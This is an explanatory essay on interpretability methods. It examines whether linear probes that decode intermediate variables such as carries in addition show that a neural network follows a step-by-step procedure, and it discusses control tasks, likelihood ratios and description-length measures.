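# Decoding intermediate variables as evidence that a neural network computes step by step

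## Procedures, lookup tables and what a probe reads

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the coefficients, called weights, until the outputs are correct, but nobody specifies the method. A network that adds numbers correctly may therefore work column by column or in some quite different way. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, often investigate this by looking for intermediate variables, the quantities that a step-by-step method computes on the way from input to answer. Examples include the carry in addition, the current position of the pieces in a board game, and the set of places reached but not yet explored in route-finding. Researchers usually look for these variables with a probe, a small model trained to predict the chosen quantity from the numbers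 inside the network. A probe's success is not enough to show that the network computes the quantity, and concluding that the network works step by step requires further evidence still.

### Three ways to add 57 and 48

To add 57 and 48 column by column, one first adds the units, 7 + 8 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1. The tens then give 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column has no other digits, so the carried 1 becomes the leading digit and the answer is 105.

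*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models add, gives the rule in general form. For each column, let r be the sum of its digits and c the carry from the column to its right. The digit to write is s = (r + c) mod 10, the remainder after dividing r + c by 10, and the number of whole tens in r + c becomes the carry into the next column. In the units column of 57 + 48, r is 15 and c is 0; in the tens column, r is 9 and c is 1.

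This is a procedure, meaning a computation that reaches its answer through intermediate variables and reuses the same operations across inputs. If the sum changes to 67 + 48, the calculation in the units column and the resulting carry stay the same, and only the calculation in the tens column changes.

A lookup table pairs whole inputs with answers and has no intermediate values. A table for adding two numbers from 00 to 99 needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 lines, one of which pairs (57, 48) with 105. The line for (67, 48) is separate, so an error in one doesn't affect the other. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a lookup table can implement any finite function that a system could compute using internal representations, so tables can't be ruled out on principle.

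The third possibility is a set of heuristics, partial rules that each respond to one pattern in the input and favour the answers compatible with it. Take three rules for 57 + 48:

- If the first number ends in 7 and the second in 8, favour answers ending in 5.
- If the first number is in the fifties and the second in the forties, favour answers from 90 to 108.
- If the first number is above 55 and the second above 45, favour answers above 100.

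Each rule adds some weight to every answer it allows, and 105 is the only answer that all three allow. No step computes a carry. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that several language models do short sums in roughly this way. In Meta's Llama3-8B, they found a single unit that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of 158, and small increases from many units with other patterns add to this to make 158 the model's answer.

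Procedures and lookup tables are harder to separate in practice than in definition. Most people remember 7 + 8 rather than work it out. Column addition, as schools teach it, combines a table of 100 single-digit sums with a rule for carrying, so the procedure itself includes lookup. The procedure saves storage. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) compares table sizes for multiplication. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, while a table for a hundred numbers by a hundred has 10,000 entries and takes about 70,000 bits. With rules for carrying and shifting, the small table works for numbers of any length, whereas the large one only covers numbers of up to two digits.

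Choi goes further, saying that a system knows addition only if its description stays the same size as the numbers grow. That excludes a hardware adder, which needs more gates for every extra digit. This is too strict for the present question. An adder passes a carry from column to column and puts every pair of numbers through the same gates, so it follows a procedure, even though it can only add numbers up to a fixed length. A language model has a fixed number of layers and may be in a similar position. A system follows a procedure if its remembered pieces produce a carry that later steps use, rather than contributing directly to whole answers.

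### Why correct answers do not settle it

Suppose a network trains on 8,000 of the 10,000 two-digit pairs and then gets the other 2,000 right. This rules out a table of the training pairs, which would have no entries for the rest, but it doesn't rule out partial rules. The rule about final digits and the rule about fifties and forties each apply to 100 pairs, and the rule about numbers above 55 and 45 applies to more than 2,000. A network that had learned enough rules of this kind would answer many pairs outside its training set. Success on the held-out pairs is therefore good evidence that the network generalises, but rather poor evidence that it does so by carrying.

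Even a lookup table is harder to rule out in large language models, because it is hard to know which sums were absent from the training text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, note that one copy of a test set in the training text can be enough to inflate a score. There are also only about half a million additions of two whole numbers with a result of at most 1,000, and a model with billions of weights could in principle store a large share of them.

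Longer numbers make a better test. A column procedure learned on two-digit numbers might also work on five-digit ones, while a table of two-digit pairs or a rule about answers from 90 to 108 would not. But failure on longer numbers doesn't rule out a column procedure, because the hardware adder computes real carries and still fails on numbers with more columns than it has. Success isn't conclusive either, because a tester can run only a finite number of trials, and some collection of rules fits all of them.

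*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks, one with loops and one a plain chain, whose outputs have the same probabilities for every input at the moment they are read. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output can tell the two apart. Recording a single interior unit, with a sensor that is wrong a tenth of the time, identifies the right network at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

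He and colleagues also examined 30 trained networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 were perfectly accurate. The researchers copied internal units from one run into another to find the fewest that would reliably transfer the odd-or-even value. It took two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This difference is milder than the one between a procedure and a lookup table, since all 30 networks hold the value somewhere, but accuracy didn't reveal even this milder difference.

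### Inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or whole numbers. Llama3-8B treats every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it reads "226 − 68 =" as four tokens and must produce 158 in one step. Other models, including Qwen3-4B, the Alibaba model that Wen and colleagues studied, write a number digit by digit from the left. For 57 + 48, such a model must write the leading 1 first, although the column method finds that digit last. If the model uses carries, it must compute them internally before it writes the first digit.

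The network turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B). An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for a particular input.

A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the network computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then brings in a weighted mixture of their information. Several attention heads do this side by side, each with its own weights. The MLP works on each position separately. It maps the position's vector to a longer one by matrix multiplication, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and maps the result back to the original length. Nikankin and colleagues examined the entries of the longer vector,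 which are called units or neurons. On short sums in Llama3-8B, they found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the upper half of the network then build up the answer.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total at that position, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the step as

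h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output,

so that the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that the layers have added since. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. A digit of the input, or some by-product of early processing, can therefore remain readable long after the network has any use for it.

### Reading activations and changing them

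To look for the carry, a researcher runs the network on many sums, records the activation h at one layer and one position each time, and labels it: 1 for 57 + 48, where the units carry, and 0 for 52 + 41, where they do not. The network itself stays frozen. The researcher then fits a probe to predict the label from h. A linear probe may only take weighted sums of the activation's entries. For a variable with distinct classes it computes

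prediction = softmax(Wh + b),

where W has one row of weights for each class, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a numerical variable, such as a running total, it computes w·h + b, a single weighted sum plus an offset.

Researchers fit the probe on some of the recorded sums and test it on others. A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by accident, so a variable counts as decodable only if the probe predicts it on sums that weren't used for fitting. The probe's accuracy must also be compared with a baseline. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 produce a carry, so if all pairs are equally common, always answering "no carry" is right 55% of the time. Further controls are needed to separate what the probe contributes from what the network contributes.

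Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version to follow a network's own target classes from layer to layer. They found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, and attributed this to the training objective, which requires separable classes at the last layer. A probe for the final answer in arithmetic also decodes what the network is trained to output. Nikankin and colleagues trained one to pick among 1,000 possible answers in Llama3-8B, and it did well only at the last position and from layer 16 onwards. That helps to locate where the answer forms, but a model that is about to output an answer must represent it somewhere. The training objective doesn't directly require the model to represent a carry, so finding one is more interesting but also harder to interpret.

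In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) identifies the main difficulty as the fact that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its accuracy shows what information the activations contain but not whether the network uses it. The partial rules for 57 + 48 illustrate this. A network could have one unit for each of the 100 pairs of final digits, with each unit favouring the answers that have the right last digit. Of these units, 45 are active only when the ones column carries. A linear probe that adds up those 45 can read the carry without error, even though the network never carries anything.

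In activation patching, researchers change a network's activations rather than only reading them. They copy activations from one run into another and observe the output. For example, if copying one component's activations from a run on 21 + 17 into a run on 226 − 68 makes the correct answer, 158, less likely, that component matters to the answer. A narrower form, the interchange intervention, copies only the part thought to hold a particular variable.

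Such tests have already cast doubt on some apparent carries. Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, searched a language model for the carry in two-digit addition and at first seemed to find it in the middle layers, at the last token. They concluded that the signal was probably the tens digit of the answer. In their test pairs that digit changed whenever the carry did, much as it does between 57 + 48 = 105 and 57 + 41 = 98, and the effect disappeared when they used random pairs that broke the link. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for the incoming carry and an attempt to change the model's answer by shifting activations along the probe's direction. The result was negative when compared with equal shifts in random directions, but the test covered only one token and one layer,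 so it would have missed a carry spread over several.

Suppose a network adds correctly, and a linear probe decodes the carry from its activations on sums not used to train the probe. What can we conclude about how the network adds?

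## How a decoded variable counts as evidence for a procedure

On its own, decoding the carry is weak evidence of how the network adds. It favours column addition more strongly the less likely the same result would be if the network added in some other way. Researchers can therefore strengthen the argument before they fit a probe by working out which results they would expect from column addition but not from other methods.

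### From a procedure to predictions

A researcher starts by writing the procedure as a graph, with a node for each variable and arrows to the variables that depend on it. In column addition, arrows run from each column's digits to their sum, and from that sum and the incoming carry to that column's answer digit and the next carry.

The graph gives every node a value for every input. For 57 + 48, the units digits sum to 15 and the tens digits to 9, and both columns carry. For 52 + 41, the sums are 3 and 9, and neither column carries. The tens digits have the same sum in both cases, but the tens digit of the answer is 0 in the first and 9 in the second because only the first has a carry from the units column.

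The arrows also constrain where the values should appear. If the network uses the carry to find the tens digit, the carry should be decodable at an earlier layer than that digit, and at a position from which later layers can read it. In a model that writes the leading digit first, that position can be no later than the last token of the question. A strict column method would produce the units carry before the tens carry, although a network might compute both at once.

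The researcher then fits probes at each layer and position. Belinkov traces probing to studies of word vectors from 2015, but this practice owes much to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which compared linear probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio found that in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The later layers did not add information about the image. They cite the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing can only preserve or lose information about the original input. The information instead becomes easier for a linear probe to use with depth. Likewise, the digits of 57 + 48 already determine the carry, so any network that retains the digits has that information, whatever method it uses.

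The last step is to do the same for rival procedures and look for inputs on which the procedures give the same answer but compute different intermediate values.

### Nested arithmetic in recurrent networks

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) made this whole argument in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, where "diagnostic classifiers" is their name for probes. They trained recurrent networks to evaluate expressions such as (5 − (2 − 3)), built from whole numbers between −10 and 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets around every operation. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single vector, the hidden state, after each.

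The researchers considered two ways to evaluate such an expression from left to right. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. This requires tracking whether the minus signs outside the current bracket reverse the operation. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the outer result until the bracket closes.

| Symbol just read in (5 − (2 − 3)) | Cumulative strategy | Recursive strategy |
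|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 |
| first closing bracket | 6 | 6 |

Both strategies give 6, so the answer can't tell them apart, but their values after the 2 and the 3 can.

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have extra controls over how much of the old hidden state to keep. Each network had a hidden state of 15 values. The training set had 3,000 expressions of each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numbers), and the test expressions had up to nine numbers. Three of the simple networks learned nothing about the structure. Most of the GRUs handled the new lengths, and their errors grew slowly as expressions got longer.

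The researchers then fitted linear probes to the best GRU. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the decoded values had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another probe tested whether the GRU encoded if the cumulative strategy was adding or subtracting at each point. It was 98% to 100% accurate on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% on those with nine. The researchers concluded that the GRU follows a strategy roughly like the cumulative one.

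This is good evidence for the cumulative strategy over the recursive one, since both sets of probes had the same form and read the same hidden states. The two strategies share some values, as the table shows, so even a purely cumulative network would score above zero on the recursive probes, and the 0.52 doesn't mean that the network is half recursive. The result is weaker evidence against other alternatives. The running total is the answer the expression would have if it ended there, and training already required the network to output the answers to short expressions through a weighted sum of its hidden state. A network that kept a rough estimate of the answer by other means might also do well on the cumulative probe.

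The results on right-branching expressions, such as (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))), fit the cumulative strategy badly. These expressions should be easier under that strategy, because all their brackets close at the end and it never has to go back to an earlier sign. But the probes for the cumulative strategy were inaccurate on them, and the GRUs' own answers were much worse than on left-branching expressions such as (((5 − 2) − 3) + 7). Hupkes and colleagues did not explain the mismatch. It could arise if the networks added or subtracted each number according to the sign just before it. This rule gives the right answer to every left-branching expression, but for (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))) it gives 7 rather than 13. The decoded values also changed smoothly from symbol to symbol, whereas under the cumulative strategy they should jump. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a philosophical account of explainable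 AI, cites the experiment as an example of finding out how a system does what it does. That seems fair if "how" means which of the two candidate strategies is closer to what the network does.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, similarly compared two possible procedures in a one-layer transformer. The task was to find the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. Since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the network could square both numbers and subtract, or find their sum and difference and multiply. After the attention step, probes decoded a² and −b² almost perfectly, but could hardly decode a + b or a − b.

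The failure to find a + b and a − b, even with nonlinear probes, is evidence against a procedure that multiplies them. Finding a² is weaker evidence about which procedure the network uses. Because a² depends only on a, a probe might find it wherever the network has copied a. A network that multiplied a + b by a − b would also need to bring a and b together, so a probe might find a² there too. But a lookup table wouldn't compute a + b or a − b either, so the probe results alone can favor one procedure over the other without showing that the network follows any procedure.

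### The evidence as a likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule makes this reasoning exact. Let H be the hypothesis that the network runs the procedure, and D the finding that a probe decodes the variable. Then

odds of H after D = odds of H before D × P(D | H) / P(D | not H),

where P(D | H) is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true. The fraction is the likelihood ratio.

How strongly a decodable carry supports column addition depends on how often the carry would also be decodable in networks that add in other ways. As a made-up example, suppose it would be decodable in 95% of networks that add by columns and in 90% of the others. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so someone who thought column addition 50% likely should now think it 51% likely, and the finding is very weak evidence. If the second figure were 10%, the ratio would be 9.5, and the same probe accuracy would raise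 the probability from 50% to 90%.

Failure to decode the carry would also be stronger evidence against column addition in the second case. It would be 18 times as likely without column addition as with it (0.90/0.05), compared with twice as likely in the first case (0.10/0.05). It still wouldn't be conclusive, because a network can use a carry that it encodes nonlinearly or spreads over several positions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating the choice of what to examine, such as one unit or a whole population of units, as a separate hypothesis.

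P(D | not H) is the hardest term to estimate, because "not H" includes lookup tables, sets of heuristics and every other procedure. It is the average probability of D under these alternatives, weighted by how plausible each one is. For the network with one unit for each pair of final digits, the probability of D is 1, since a linear probe reads the carry from those units without error. An experiment that compares two procedures gives the likelihood ratio for those two but leaves the rest of the average unknown.

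*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in large language models, suggests that the denominator is often high. It found that decodability was "nearly universal but heavily shared" between related concepts. If almost any arithmetical quantity is decodable, finding one is weak evidence for a procedure that uses it. Sharing also makes it harder to combine results, because ratios from several probes can be multiplied only if the findings are independent under each hypothesis. For example, a probe for the units carry and a probe for "the units sum is at least 10" are the same test.

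*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) also formulates probing as a likelihood-ratio test, but each hypothesis pairs a representation with a probe. The ratio indicates which pair better predicts the labels and does not compare procedures.

### What makes the ratio larger

Nobody can look these probabilities up, so researchers have to design tests for which the denominator is plausibly small. It helps to choose a variable that is hard to obtain from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring this with a floor, the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already allows, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The useful figure is then

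(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For the units carry, the 55% baseline from always answering "no carry" is too low, because someone who sees only one of the two digits can reach 75% by guessing a carry whenever that digit is above 5. A probe with 75% accuracy may therefore be reading a single digit. With both digits, the baseline rises to 100%, because the carry depends only on whether their sum reaches 10. A linear probe can compute this itself if the activations encode the digits' sizes. The sign in nested arithmetic is a better target because it depends on how many of the minus signs around a number apply to it, which a weighted sum of the symbols doesn't give.

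Garg applied the method to a network trained on moves in Othello, a board game in which discs can change colour after players place them. Simple features that recorded who placed each disc, and ignored every later change, predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. The published linear probe for the same labels reached only 74%. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, the simple features reached 81% and a linear probe reached 99%. Only the 99% score is evidence that the network keeps track of the colour changes, but Garg notes that the method doesn't test whether the network uses this information.

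Timing can also lower the denominator, if the value appears where the procedure needs it and not before. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, looked for the 9 in sums such as 2 + 3 × 3 inside Meta's LLaMA 3.2-3B. A linear probe could already decode such intermediate results after the first layer, but a linear probe can approximate a product from the digits alone. Over all pairs of digits from 1 to 9, a weighted sum of the two digits accounts for 88% of the variation in their product. The researchers also applied the model's own output step to its intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens, to see which token ranked highest at each layer. The intermediate result ranked highest in at least one layer for 2,799 of 4,401 correctly answered prompts (64%), and only from layer 16 onwards. This late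 appearance fits a computed value much better than the early probe result does. In the remaining 36%, the model may have held the value in another form or found the answer without it.

A matched network that fails the task gives a more direct estimate of the denominator. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) decoded a running sum much more accurately from a network that multiplies four-digit numbers correctly than from one of the same size that almost always fails. An untrained baseline, which is the same architecture with its random initial weights, is easier to obtain but rules out less, because it hasn't learned a rival method.

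Errors are also informative because the true carry and the carry the network acts on can differ. When the network answers correctly, the two are the same, and no probe can separate them. Suppose it answers 95 to 57 + 48, which is what column addition gives if the units carry is dropped. A decoded carry of 0 on that run would support the procedure, while a decoded carry of 1 would suggest that the probe reads something the answer did not depend on. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues could not make this check because they kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly.

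Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B got about 14% of the digits wrong when adding three ten-digit numbers. Most wrong digits were off by one, as a wrong carry would make them. But the researchers inferred the wrong carry from the wrong digit, assuming that the model had the column sum right, so they did not observe the wrong carry independently. A more useful test combined the decoded value of one variable with the true value of the other. A decoded column sum with the true carry gave the correct digit 96.0% of the time, while a decoded carry with the true column sum gave it only 90.5% of the time. The decoded carry was therefore less reliable, as one would expect if wrong carries caused the errors.

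Other decoded values can be correct even when the model's output is wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes separate probes for the result a model is about to write and for the true result, at each step of its written working. In the best layers, probes for the model's result reached about 92% accuracy, and probes for the true result reached 80% to 90%. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines only trials on which a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the last layer still recovered the correct value in 74% of these trials.

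## When the probe computes the variable itself

When a probe recovers the correct value from a network that has output the wrong one, the network may have computed the value and failed to use it, or the probe may have worked it out from other information in the activations. The second explanation is possible whenever the input determines the variable. If the activations preserve the digits of 57 and 48, a large enough probe can learn to add them, and its success shows only that the digits are still there. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) states that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training examples can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

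### Information and ease of access

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, stated the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a variable T and activations R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T at the start, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. For the units carry, which is 1 for 45% of digit pairs, H(T) is 0.99 bits.

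The network computes R from the input S, so by the data processing inequality R can't hold more information about T than S does. If no two inputs produce the same activations, one can in principle recover S from R, so R can't hold less either, and I(T; R) = I(T; S). Since the digits determine the carry, every layer that preserves the digits holds all 0.99 bits of information about the carry, whether or not the network ever computes it.

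Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs never produce identical activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under certain conditions, transformers that read from left to right give any two different prompts different vectors at the last token, with probability one. Exceptions are possible if, for example, two tokens have exactly the same starting vector or the weights are rounded, but the researchers found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. The proof covers networks with random initial weights as well as trained ones, so even an untrained network's activations contain enough information to determine the carry. Extracting it is a separate problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes this problem for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, whose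 activations match only one input text but make that text difficult to find efficiently.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter lower bound on I(T; R). But they also saw that this makes probing rather pointless for studying networks. From a perfect probe for the carry, we would learn that digits determine carries, which we already knew.

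The main reply, which they accept, is that probes are useful for measuring how easy a variable is to extract. Ease of extraction also matters to the network, because attention heads and MLPs both begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. The next layer can use a carry that a weighted sum can read, while a carry that is only implicit in the digits may need further processing. Their experiments show how much ease of extraction affects the results. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from BERT, a Google language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory BERT's vectors hold at least as much information, but in six of eleven languages the probes extracted no more from them. In Turkish, the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText.

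Many researchers restrict the probe to keep it from computing the variable itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), for example, justifies linear probes as "simple enough to read what a state encodes" rather than learn the task. This justification fails for carries, which a linear probe can learn to compute.

### A linear probe can add

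The next two derivations are original here and need only school arithmetic. Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units, and let a_j and b_j be the digits in column j. The digits to the right of column k form two numbers below 10^k. Their sum is therefore below 2 × 10^k, so the carry into column k is either 0 or 1. It is 1 exactly when

Σ (a_j + b_j) · 10^j ≥ 10^k, summing over all columns j below k.

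For the hundreds column of 57 + 48, the left side is (7 + 8) × 1 + (5 + 4) × 10 = 105, which is at least 100, so there is a carry. For 52 + 41, the left side is 3 + 90 = 93, so there is no carry.

The left side is a weighted sum of the digits, and the right side is a fixed threshold. A linear probe performs exactly this calculation, so it can compute a carry even if neither it nor the network has found the carries in the lower columns. It only needs each digit's value to be readable as a weighted sum of activations, which is true, for instance, when the activations have one unit for each possible digit in each column. A linear probe could therefore decode every carry perfectly from a network that merely copied the digits to one position.

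If we divide both sides by 10^k, the digits in the column next to k have a weight of 0.1, the next ones 0.01, and so on. In practice, a probe that learns from a limited number of noisy examples is unlikely to get the small weights right, but it hardly needs them on random sums. There is a carry if the neighbouring digits add up to 10 or more, and none if they add up to 8 or less. The columns further right matter only when the total is 9, which happens 10% of the time. A probe that used just the neighbouring column would therefore be right about 95% of the time, and one that used two columns about 99.5%.

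Long carry chains are therefore a better test than random sums. For example, 57,638 + 42,361 is 99,999, with no carry anywhere, but 57,638 + 42,362 is 100,000, with a carry out of every column. The inputs differ only by one in a units digit, whose weight in the formula for the leading 1 is a ten-thousandth of the largest weight. If the network computes that carry and always stores it in the same way, a probe fitted on ordinary sums should separate these two as easily as any others. A probe that does the addition itself will probably confuse them. The test should use sums that the network answers correctly, since otherwise the network's mistakes will look like the probe's. Even if the probe fails, the network might still compute the carry but encode long chains differently from short ones.

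It also helps to choose variables that a linear probe can't compute. The column sum a + b is no better than the carry, because it is a weighted sum of the digits. The remainder (a + b) mod 10 is much better. In the tens column it is an intermediate value, because the network must still add the incoming carry before it writes the digit.

To see why a linear probe can't compute the remainder, suppose that the activations encode a and b separately. The probe's score for any class is then one part that depends on a, plus another that depends on b, plus a constant. Let D(a, b) be the score for remainder 0 minus the score for remainder 5, and consider only the digits 0 and 5. The remainder is 0 for 0 + 0 and 5 + 5, and 5 for 0 + 5 and 5 + 0, so a correct probe needs

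D(0, 0) > 0, D(5, 5) > 0, D(0, 5) < 0 and D(5, 0) < 0.

But because the contributions of a and b simply add up,

D(0, 0) + D(5, 5) = D(0, 5) + D(5, 0).

The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, so no such probe exists. The same argument works for a in {2, 7} and b in {1, 6}, where the remainders are 3, 8, 8 and 3. The 100 digit pairs fall into 25 blocks of four like this. The probe must get at least one pair wrong in each block, so its accuracy can't exceed 75% when all pairs are equally common.

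If a linear probe does better than 75%, something before the probe has combined the two digits. Column addition could have done this, but a set of heuristics with one unit for each digit pair would also do it. The random nonlinear layers of an untrained network might do it too, to some extent.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe can only memorise the labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

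They tested this with 45 part-of-speech tags and the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, giving a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was 97.3% accurate on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a common method of restraining probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

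Control tasks are good at exposing probes that memorise, but the linear probe for the carry computes a simple rule. If we give every pair of digits a random carry label, almost any assignment will contain four pairs arranged like those in the second derivation, so a linear probe working from separate digits will make many mistakes. On the real carries it will be right, so it will score high on selectivity even though it computes the carry itself.

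Pimentel and colleagues objected that there is nothing wrong with memorising, since much linguistic knowledge consists of facts about individual words. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a more basic difficulty. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that puts trainable vectors before the text and has GPT-2 itself output the label. They also ran all three on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

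| Accuracy (%) | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Random labels, trained GPT-2 | Random labels, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

Accuracy on random labels was much lower when GPT-2 had random weights than when it was trained, so it doesn't depend only on the probe. Training evidently makes words easier to identify, which helps any method that memorises labels for them. Two layers can therefore differ in selectivity merely because words are easier to identify from one than from the other. The two controls also lead to different conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8. With random weights, however, it does barely better than always choosing the most common tag, which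 suggests that it learns the least on its own.

### Untrained networks and raw inputs

The untrained baseline tests whether the architecture already supplies what the probe needs. In the table, a linear probe on a network with random weights identifies 38.8% of the tags, compared with 12.6% for always choosing the most common tag, so the untrained layers account for part of the probe's success. The baseline is most useful for variables like the remainder, which a linear probe can decode only if something has already combined the digits.

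Comparing the trained network with an untrained one is less useful for the carry. In an untrained network, attention may mix up the digits so that a linear probe can't easily tell the tens from the units. Training could teach the network to copy each digit neatly to the last position, where a linear probe could add them. The probe would then do much better on the trained network, even if that network used only heuristics. The difference would show that training made the digits easier to decode.

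A raw-input baseline tests whether the probe could compute the variable itself. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to the input, encoded with one unit for each digit in each column, instead of to the network's activations. For the carry, this baseline would reach nearly 100% accuracy, so high accuracy from the activations is weak evidence that the network computes the carry. Garg's simple features for Othello serve the same purpose.

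The result depends on how one encodes the input. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with two encodings of single words: fastText vectors, and vectors that identified the word but initially contained nothing else about it. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. Probes reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT, 0.39 with fastText and 0.64 with the word identities. BERT's advantage was therefore 0.16 bits over fastText and 0.41 bits over the word identities. If a probe can decode the carry perfectly from the raw input, decoding it from the network can't show whether the network computes it.

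*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that it makes no difference whether a random control is applied to the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, or to the representations, as Pimentel and colleagues did. The conflicting results on prompting in the GPT-2 experiment suggest that running both controls is safer in practice.

### Counting the effort

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how hard it is to predict the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this difficulty as the length of a message. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels lets her use fewer bits to send them, but the total must also include the bits needed to convey the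 probe.

In their simpler version, the online code, Alice sends the first small block of t₁ labels without any prediction, which costs log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1),

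where p_i(block i + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next. A probe that learns the pattern from few examples produces a short message, while one that must memorise case by case produces a long one.

Voita and Titov applied this method to the real and random tags in ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. On the first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones, but the real tags needed a message of 96 kilobits and the random ones needed 515. On the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% compared with 93.7%), but the real tags still needed a shorter message (173 kilobits compared with 302). A second coding method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results. Researchers can therefore use description length to detect memorisation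 without having to find the right probe size by hand.

A probe that computes the variable itself can still give a short description if the rule is simple. A few examples are enough for it to learn that large neighbouring digits produce a carry, so the description would be short even if the activations held only the digits. It is therefore useful to compare the description length from the activations with the one from the raw digits. If the activations give a much shorter description, the network has made the carry easier to obtain than it was in the input.

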